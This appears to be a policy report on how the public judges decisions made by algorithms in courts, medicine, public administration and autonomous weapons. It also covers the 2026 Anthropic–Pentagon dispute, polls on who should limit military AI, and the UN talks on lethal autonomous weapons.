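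Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a pattern similar to that in the much larger study. Their 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair and saw little difference between human judges and judges assisted by AI, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

In the larger study, the judge's involvement closed the whole gap for White and conservative participants but only part of it for Black liberals, who may have had less confidence in the judge, the algorithm or both. A court could therefore satisfy the average American but seem unfair to people with more reason to worry about racial bias.

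Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Experiments on machine advice add to this worry, because people who can overrule a machine often defer to it. The public seems to care much more about whether a person is involved than about what that person does.

### Patients who think a machine will overlook them

In the experiments reported in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), patients were also less likely to use care from an AI than the same care from a human, whether the choice was real or hypothetical. They would pay more to switch from an AI to an equally good human provider than to switch the other way.

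Longoni and colleagues attribute this mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. Someone could accept that a program diagnoses most people correctly and still doubt that it would be right about them. Consistent with this explanation, people who considered themselves more unique were more resistant. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

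People accepted the AI for other patients, which may help explain why participants in the drone experiment did not bring up dignity. People may mind when a machine treats them as a data point, but overlook the same objection when the targets are insurgents in a distant country. Villagers who live near the targets might be quicker to think of it.

Researchers disagreed about how much accuracy matters to patients. In three of their 2019 studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants to compare a human provider with either another human or an AI for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. They emphasised that a provider's better performance influenced participants less when that provider was an AI. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that participants still preferred the AI whenever it was more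 accurate.

On the studies' seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI. For skin cancer screening, the average was 4.64 when the AI was slightly better and 5.97 when it was much better. For pacemaker surgery, the averages were 5.25 and 5.48. A larger safety advantage persuaded few additional people in the drone experiment, but the screening result shows that a larger advantage sometimes makes a difference.

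In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decisional process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, and argued that people weigh their dislike of it against accuracy and price. They cited a conjoint experiment in which participants chose among providers who were 81%, 84% or 87% accurate and charged $20, $40 or $60. Whether the provider was human mattered most, followed closely by accuracy, and price mattered much less.

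That ranking depends on the options participants were given. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and it would probably have mattered more over a wider range. Participants also differed greatly. The average score for having an automated provider was −30, with a standard deviation of 52. If the scores followed a bell curve, over a quarter of participants would have preferred the machine at the same price and accuracy, despite the average aversion.

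These experiments took place before patients could describe their symptoms to a capable chatbot. A chatbot that asks about someone's history may seem more attentive to what is unusual about them, which could reduce resistance without necessarily improving the diagnosis. Over half of the research Biały and colleagues reviewed is more recent, from 2023 or 2024. They write that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical when it replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties. This fits the 2019 finding about AI that supports a doctor, and Bigman and Gray's similar result for surgery.

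### Reasons for a refusal

A public office can show that it has considered someone's case by explaining its decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much such explanations help by showing 4,250 people in Germany three refusals. The refused applicants were an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a graduate who wanted to do a master's degree in psychology.

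Some participants read letters signed by an official, and others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also randomly varied the reasons given. Some letters gave none, some mentioned only "applicable regulations", and some listed general criteria. The rest added a reason specific to the applicant. In one version, the mother's chosen daycare centres were full. In another, she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

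Participants rated the human decisions as fairer overall. The gap was at least 0.47 points on a seven-point scale when the letter gave no reason or only a general one, but about 0.2 points when it gave a specific reason. Telling applicants why they had failed worked about as well as telling them what would have changed the result.

Specific reasons also mattered more than the official's signature. According to the researchers' model, participants rated an automated refusal with a specific reason 0.5 to 0.6 points fairer than a signed refusal with no reason. Even the empty reference to regulations added 0.3 to 0.4 points, so officials could gain some goodwill without explaining anything, though they would gain much more from a real explanation.

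In the court experiments, clear reasoning helped humans and algorithms about equally, whereas specific reasons helped automated offices more than human-run ones. This may be because participants read different kinds of explanation. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* told them that the algorithm's reasoning was easy to follow, but not what the reasoning was. The German letters gave the actual reason, which showed that the program had considered the applicant's circumstances. If people fear that machines ignore the details of individual cases, a specific reason addresses that fear.

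The remaining gap was distinguishable from zero for the mother, but not for the asylum seeker or the student. Participants may have cared more about having a person decide where a small child goes, though the study did not test this.

Henning and Langenbach also cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions in areas such as traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions. Yet their own participants rated human decisions about admissions as fairer. The type of public service alone therefore does not predict whether people will object to a machine.

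### Errors and oversight in government

Explanations may matter less if a program is often wrong. For *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin recruited 294 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate algorithmic decisions and another 305 to rate human ones. Each person read 30 short descriptions and rated how much they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to 100. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to parole, and between 10% and 50% of them were mistaken.

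| Who makes the decision | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| A program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.9 |
| A program, after the organisation notifies citizens | −3.9 |
| People | −8.7 |
| A program, with neither oversight nor notification | −26.4 |

Each increase of ten percentage points in an algorithm's error rate lowered its rating by 10.8 points. Oversight by a professional raised the rating by 34 points compared with having neither oversight nor notification. By that measure, an algorithm that is wrong 40% of the time with an overseer seems about as legitimate as one that is wrong 10% of the time with neither.

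This looks like human-washing, but respondents read about the overseer just after the error rate and may have reasonably assumed that the overseer would correct the mistakes. The text did not say whether the overseer had the power to do so.

In Waldman and Martin's study, oversight added 19 points for parole and 17 for police patrols compared with notification alone, but made no clear difference for potholes. They had expected it to help least for the most important decisions. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) also varied human involvement, in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Henning and Langenbach cite this work as evidence that more human oversight can make automated decisions seem fairer.

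Respondents also rated algorithmic decisions about parole and health services 13 to 14 points lower in legitimacy than those about potholes. They rated human decisions on the same subjects 10 to 12 points lower, so most of the drop had little to do with machines. People seem harder to satisfy when more is at stake, whether a person or an algorithm decides.

Each additional ten percentage points of error reduced the legitimacy of human decisions by 14.8 points more than that of algorithmic ones. This seems to contradict Dietvorst's finding about lost confidence, but Waldman and Martin's respondents read an error rate, while Dietvorst's participants watched the forecasts. People may forgive a machine's error rate more easily than a mistake they have seen it make. Waldman and Martin's respondents also rated either humans or programs, so none compared the two.

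### A budget written by an algorithm

Decisions about parole, daycare and medical care affect particular people, who can at least ask for a reason. An algorithm that sets policy for a whole population raises a different problem. Waldman and Martin discuss an earlier experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020) that measured the legitimacy of such policy decisions in the European Union.

In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about the EU's annual budget. All saw the same allocation of money, but the descriptions differed in who had decided it: politicians alone, an algorithm alone, or politicians passing an algorithm's proposal. The table compares the two arrangements involving an algorithm against politicians deciding alone, on five-point scales.

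| What participants judged | Algorithm alone | Politicians pass an algorithm's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate (throughput) | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals (output) | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Whether they accepted the budget (output) | −0.35 | No clear difference |

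Participants liked an identical budget less when an algorithm had written it. Starke and Lünich had expected them to rate the algorithm's results higher, since people often think of computers as objective. Giving politicians the final decision restored confidence in the process and the results, much as a reviewing judge did in the court experiments. But it did not fully restore the sense that citizens had a say.

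That loss started from a low level, because participants rated citizens' influence at only 1.9 out of 5 even when politicians decided alone. The volunteers were not representative of Germans, let alone of EU citizens. Still, the result suggests that human approval can make a decision seem fair without making it seem democratic.

### How the domains compare

Courts can reduce objections to machine decisions by hearing defendants, and public offices can do so by explaining refusals, but armies offer neither to a drone's target. Armies can still offer greater accuracy and leave the final decision to a human, which also reduce objections in civilian life. The table leaves out driving because the dilemma experiments show a preference for human drivers but show little about what would change it.

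| Domain | Preferred decision-maker | Main objection to the machine | What changes minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A human, at least for the final decision | It will hit the wrong people, or should not decide whom to kill | Less risk to civilians; rivals that have the weapons |
| Courts | A judge, with or without a program's advice | It is less accurate and less thorough | A hearing, clear reasoning, or a judge with the final say |
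| Medicine | A doctor, or a doctor supported by AI | It overlooks what is unique about the patient | Clearly better accuracy, personalised care, or a doctor's final decision |
| Public administration | Usually a human, though some studies find the opposite | It ignores individual circumstances, makes mistakes, or leaves citizens without a say | Specific reasons, fewer errors, or human oversight |

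## What the findings mean for democratic legitimacy

When politicians passed a budget drawn up by an algorithm, German volunteers considered the process about as fair as one without an algorithm, but still felt that citizens had less of a say. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want the public to have more direct influence. They argue that states should ban these weapons because the public rejects them and the Martens Clause gives public conscience weight in the laws of war.

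### The legal weight of public conscience

Diplomats first put the Martens Clause into a treaty at The Hague in 1899, to cover situations they had not foreseen. Under the clause, as openDemocracy quotes it, people in such situations remain protected by principles of international law that come from established custom, humanity and what "the public conscience" requires.

Human Rights Watch invoked the clause in a 2012 report that helped launch the campaign for a ban. It admitted that there was no consensus about autonomous weapons, but pointed to "a large number for whom the idea is shocking and unacceptable" and asked states to take those people's views into account. That is a modest request, since a government could consider public revulsion and still buy the weapons.

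Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where a treaty has no relevant rule, so public opinion cannot make anything illegal. Some lawyers also use it to choose the more humane meaning of an unclear rule. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, and a weapon could be illegal because it shocks people.

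Only the broadest reading of the Martens Clause would make autonomous weapons unlawful without a new treaty, and the best-known test case gives that reading little support. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause still applies to new military technology. But despite decades of public protest, the court did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be illegal in every circumstance.

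Campaigners don't need the broadest reading of the clause because they mainly want a new treaty. In arguing for one, they can use the clause to support the moral claim that governments writing the laws of war should listen to the public.

One reply from governments that oppose a ban is that existing law is sufficient. Carpenter heard this argument at the first Geneva talks in 2014 and described it in Good Authority. An army already breaks the law if it sends a drone that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians into a town, so there may be no gap for the clause to fill. Campaigners can answer that the existing rules assume a person who weighs the harm to civilians and can stand trial for getting it wrong. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the weapons are too opaque and unpredictable for courts to easily hold operators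 or developers accountable.

The other reply is that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to measure conscience. It may also reflect self-interest or fears based on "hype". In a study by Press, Sagan and Valentino, about half of Americans would have approved a nuclear strike that killed 25,000 civilians. This result is awkward for anyone who uses polls to determine what conscience requires, because polls should presumably also count when they favour a terrible weapon.

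Campaigners have a good legal answer to this. The clause protects people where no specific rule does, so it can add restrictions but cannot permit what a treaty forbids. The nuclear study is still a reason not to treat a poll majority as a moral authority.

It is also unclear whose conscience counts. Carpenter thought that by "conscience" diplomats probably meant global opinion, which her American survey could not measure. The later Ipsos polls covered up to 28 countries, but some of their samples mainly represented wealthier people with internet access.

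### Whether the public rejects the weapons

Most people in most of the countries surveyed oppose autonomous weapons, and hype does not seem to be the main reason. When Carpenter sorted the comments of American opponents, three of the four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Very few of them mentioned a robot uprising. She proposed treating the influence of humanitarian principles on public opinion as a testable hypothesis, and considered her results strong support for it.

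Those comments are good evidence that opponents reason morally, but weaker evidence that they would always oppose the weapons. Many Americans in the drone experiment preferred the autonomous drone when it was safer, so they may morally object only to inaccurate autonomous weapons.

Campaigners for a treaty can answer the finding that people become more favourable to autonomous weapons when rivals have them, because a treaty would bind the rivals too. However, the rivals might not join or comply.

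### From opposition to a ban

Public opposition to autonomous weapons does not settle what the law should forbid. The 79% of Americans who want a human to make the final decision could get that from a rule requiring a person to approve each attack. Such a rule would still let armies use remote-controlled drones and targeting software. Jungherr and colleagues describe public opinion on military AI as "conditionally permissive", with most of the unease about fully autonomous lethal force.

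A ban on developing the weapons is harder to justify from the polls. The treaty that 74% of Americans supported in the University of Maryland's poll would have banned development, but in ITIF's poll, 71% wanted the United States to research and develop AI-controlled weapons even if it never deployed them. If both results are roughly right, at least 45% of Americans hold both views. Some of them may want research to continue only until a treaty exists, but neither poll measured this.

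The public-conscience argument is a reasonable case for negotiating limits on weapons that choose their own targets. It does not show that such weapons are already illegal or that the public wants to stop all work on them.

### Public authorisation to delegate killing

Another argument is that a state kills in its citizens' name and therefore needs their authorisation. On this view, letting a machine choose the targets is too great a change to be covered by the armed forces' existing authority. The argument concerns input legitimacy, so it would apply even if the weapons never made a mistake.

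American practice partly supports the argument. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the executive can rewrite without a vote. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and, until 2029, report to them every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These duties keep some legislators informed but do not require their consent.

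An opposing view is that the public has already authorised these weapons through elections and can withdraw that authorisation at the next one. Democracies do not normally hold a public vote on each new weapon. Citizens elect a government, the legislature funds the armed forces, and officials choose the equipment. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems for 2026, and Congress can refuse such requests.

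There is a good case for not holding a public vote on every weapon, but it is weaker when voters misunderstand what their government allows, because they can hardly withdraw an authorisation they do not know they have given. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Even specialists disagree about the current rules. Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that a Pentagon memo had apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Congressional Research Service still listed it as policy in April.

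A public vote in Congress would answer most of this argument, because legislators would have to defend their positions and voters would know what those positions were.

### Who controls the error data

As the drone experiment showed, public support for autonomous weapons can depend heavily on how accurate people believe the weapons are. Outside an experiment, the accuracy figures would come mainly from the army that wants to use the weapon and the company that sells it. Public consent is weak when it rests mainly on figures from organizations with a stake in the weapon's use.

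Independent checks on American military AI appear weak. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing. Liang adds that the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten posts for responsible AI by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

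Journalists have trouble getting information too. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. The armed forces may not have all the data either, because suppliers treat their targeting algorithms as trade secrets. This makes it hard for the military to check whether an algorithm tends to mistake civilians for fighters.

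When figures do become public, they can be unflattering. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 the algorithms in Maven, an American targeting system, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. These figures measure recognition, not civilian deaths, and Maven may have improved since. But they show that accuracy can vary greatly with conditions, which a single average would hide. An army could also mislead the public with a true figure, by publishing only the good-weather result for a system it uses in snow.

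Secrecy can have a legitimate purpose, since an enemy who knew that a weapon failed in snow would attack during a snowstorm. Citizens also depend on official figures about remote-controlled drones and ordinary air strikes, so if official control of the data invalidated consent, it would invalidate consent to most modern warfare.

Publishing every detail would expose a weapon's weaknesses, but independent inspectors with security clearance could check the figures in private. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If only the Pentagon could read it, it would help engineers more than voters. Inspectors would also need comparable data on human pilots to judge a machine's error rate.

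No experiment described so far has tested how much the source of the figures matters. Researchers could attribute the same error rates to the manufacturer for some participants and to an independent inspector for others. If the manufacturer's figures persuaded just as many people, public support would be easy to manipulate.

### What happens to a ban if machines improve

A ban justified by error rates could lose support as machines improve, as Rosendorf and colleagues also warned. If campaigners won a treaty by citing Maven's poor performance in snow, they would have to explain why the treaty should remain in force once a later system was right 95% of the time.

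Losing support in this way would not obviously be bad. If the weapons really did kill fewer civilians, keeping the ban would lead to more civilian deaths. People who changed their minds for that reason would be acting on the same concern that had made them support the ban. Research by Dill and Schubiger, which Allison and colleagues cite, indicates that public preferences in wartime often match principles of international law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. That principle would count in favour of a machine that made the distinction better than people do.

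A treaty could allow for improvements in the weapons by requiring states to review the evidence every few years. However, the review's reliability would depend on the data, and the states best able to supply data would be those that wanted the weapons. A ban based partly on error rates therefore needs independent testing as much as a decision to deploy does.

Public support also may not rise steadily as machines become more accurate, because some people still prefer a human pilot and others lose confidence in a machine after seeing it fail.

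### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought in court over limits on military AI. The Pentagon had announced in July 2025 contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

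On 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was not reliable enough, but he said they "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make the AI more reliable. Anthropic might therefore drop this limit one day, while most Americans told pollsters that a human should always make the final decision.

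On the same day, according to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted AI weapons that operate without human involvement. The Congressional Research Service found no public indication that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any comparable model, in autonomous weapons. The immediate dispute was over whether a supplier could prohibit that use in a contract.

On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

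Two courts reached opposite conclusions about separate designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a judge in San Francisco found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic maintains that it cannot alter Claude or shut it down once the military has installed it on classified systems.

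*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who argued that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse expected the court to grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

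The judges were deciding whether the government could lawfully exclude the company. Who should set limits on military AI is a separate question. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) lists the executive, private companies and Congress as candidates.

A company knows its product's weaknesses and, like any supplier, can decline to sell it for a dangerous purpose. But nobody elected its managers, and their refusal protects the public only if competitors also refuse. Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI quickly signed a deal that accepted "any lawful use".

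The president has an electoral mandate and is responsible for conducting war. But the executive can change its own rules, and in this case it penalised a company that insisted on stricter ones. A legislature can debate limits in public and apply them to every supplier. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reports that lawmakers asked Hegseth to delay the deadline and wanted Congress to help write the rules.

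The Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules on 10 June as part of the defence bill. The rules would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the systems record how they selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. However, it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It does not appear to require a person to approve each attack. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

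A law like this could give autonomous weapons the authorisation they now lack and still not require the human decision that most Americans say they want. Anyone who thinks Congress should decide has to accept that possibility. The law would still improve input and throughput legitimacy, because legislators would have voted in public and investigators would have records to examine.

### Polls on who should set the limits

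Two polls from early 2026 asked Americans about the power of AI companies to limit military use. One was ITIF's poll of 25 February. For the other, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March.

| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
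| ITIF | Companies should have the right to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Change Research | Closer to Anthropic in the dispute | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| Change Research | Closer to Hegseth in the dispute | 31% | 4% | 62% |

Between ITIF's two questions, support fell by 15 points among Democrats, not much less than the 22-point fall among Republicans, although ITIF described Democratic support as largely steady. People in both parties seem more willing to say that companies should behave responsibly than to give them a right to refuse the government.

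Change Research also asked what should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Forty-two percent said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology. Women were more likely than men to choose the company (48% versus 36%). Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic held across party lines, but Republicans sided with Hegseth by more than four to one.

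That partisan division makes the figures a poor guide to what people think about companies in general limiting military use of their products. Voters who dislike the administration may have supported Anthropic because it resisted Hegseth. Others may have agreed with the two limits without wanting companies to have the power to impose them. To separate these motives, a pollster could ask about a company that refused to let the military use its software for something popular, such as disaster relief.

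Congress was also missing from the main answers that Change Research reported. Respondents who chose "something else" often mentioned it, and one wrote that Congress should decide when and how the government can use such technology. If Congress had been on the list, some of the 42% might have preferred it. The result shows that more voters would trust the company than the military, but not that they would trust the company more than their elected representatives.

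The ITIF question combined surveillance with autonomous weapons, so some of the 53% may have been thinking mainly of their own privacy. By 50% to 35%, respondents also considered penalising Anthropic an overreach that would set a dangerous precedent rather than a national security necessity, but they answered before the government had imposed any penalty and did not yet know what it would be.

### Whether opinion changes policy

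Public opinion can influence leaders even when it has no legal force. Allison and colleagues cite three studies of this influence. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing public opinion data changed senior politicians' views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force, and Smetana and coauthors (2025) found that public preferences could affect policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons.

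The three studies are evidence that leaders do not simply ignore the public on military matters. But going by Allison and colleagues' descriptions, none of the studies concerned autonomous weapons, and a changed answer in an experiment does not show that a leader would change a vote or an order.

Leaders can also influence public opinion. Allison and colleagues note that Americans in both parties at first strongly supported arming Ukraine. After the Biden administration decided to send cluster munitions, more Democrats supported the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans opposed it. Many people may have adopted their party's position on the weapon. If the same happens with autonomous weapons, leaders who cite public support may be citing opinions they helped create.

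Jungherr and colleagues write that public opinion can restrict military AI or enable it through a "permissive consensus" that leaves leaders free to act. Politicians could use the polls on autonomous weapons to support either course. Most respondents oppose machines that choose their own targets, which is a reason for restraint, but a majority would build them if rivals did, which is a reason to go ahead.

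Steady public opposition has not changed the policy of the major military powers. Most Americans and Israelis opposed autonomous weapons in the third Ipsos poll, yet both governments still resist binding rules. Probably few people vote on this issue, since many had barely heard of the Anthropic dispute while it was in the news.

### Forums where citizens hear both sides

Deliberative forums are meant to produce better-informed opinions than ordinary polls. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people roughly at random, give them balanced information, let them question experts, and ask them to discuss the issue before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An informed minority can evidently reach a conclusion that the wider public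 accepts, at least on a subject people already know well.

For autonomous weapons, the University of Maryland's treaty poll comes closest to such a forum, because its respondents read arguments from both sides. But they answered individually and could not challenge an expert or hear one another's reasons.

A full assembly could consider separately the choices that polls tend to merge, such as whether machines may shoot down missiles and whether they may attack people. It could also ask officials how they know that a weapon is accurate. Its members would still depend on the organisers' choice of experts and on the test results the military was willing to release. However well the members deliberated, most citizens would have had no part in the deliberation, so a legislature would still have to authorise any policy the assembly recommended.

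### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on firm rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations towards an agreement to start by the end of 2026.

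The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it merely postponed the problem for another two years.

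Some observers and former military officers say states should be prepared to negotiate elsewhere if necessary. Willing governments could then write a stricter treaty without waiting for Russia or the United States. Such a treaty would turn public opposition into law in the countries that joined, but it would not bind the states most likely to build the weapons. It would also do little to reassure people who support a ban only if rival countries accept it too.

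Britain has proposed a separate, broader agreement. The prime minister's office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The proposal includes independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. If governments applied both commitments to weapons, voters could better judge claims about accuracy, but armed forces often seek exemptions from such rules.
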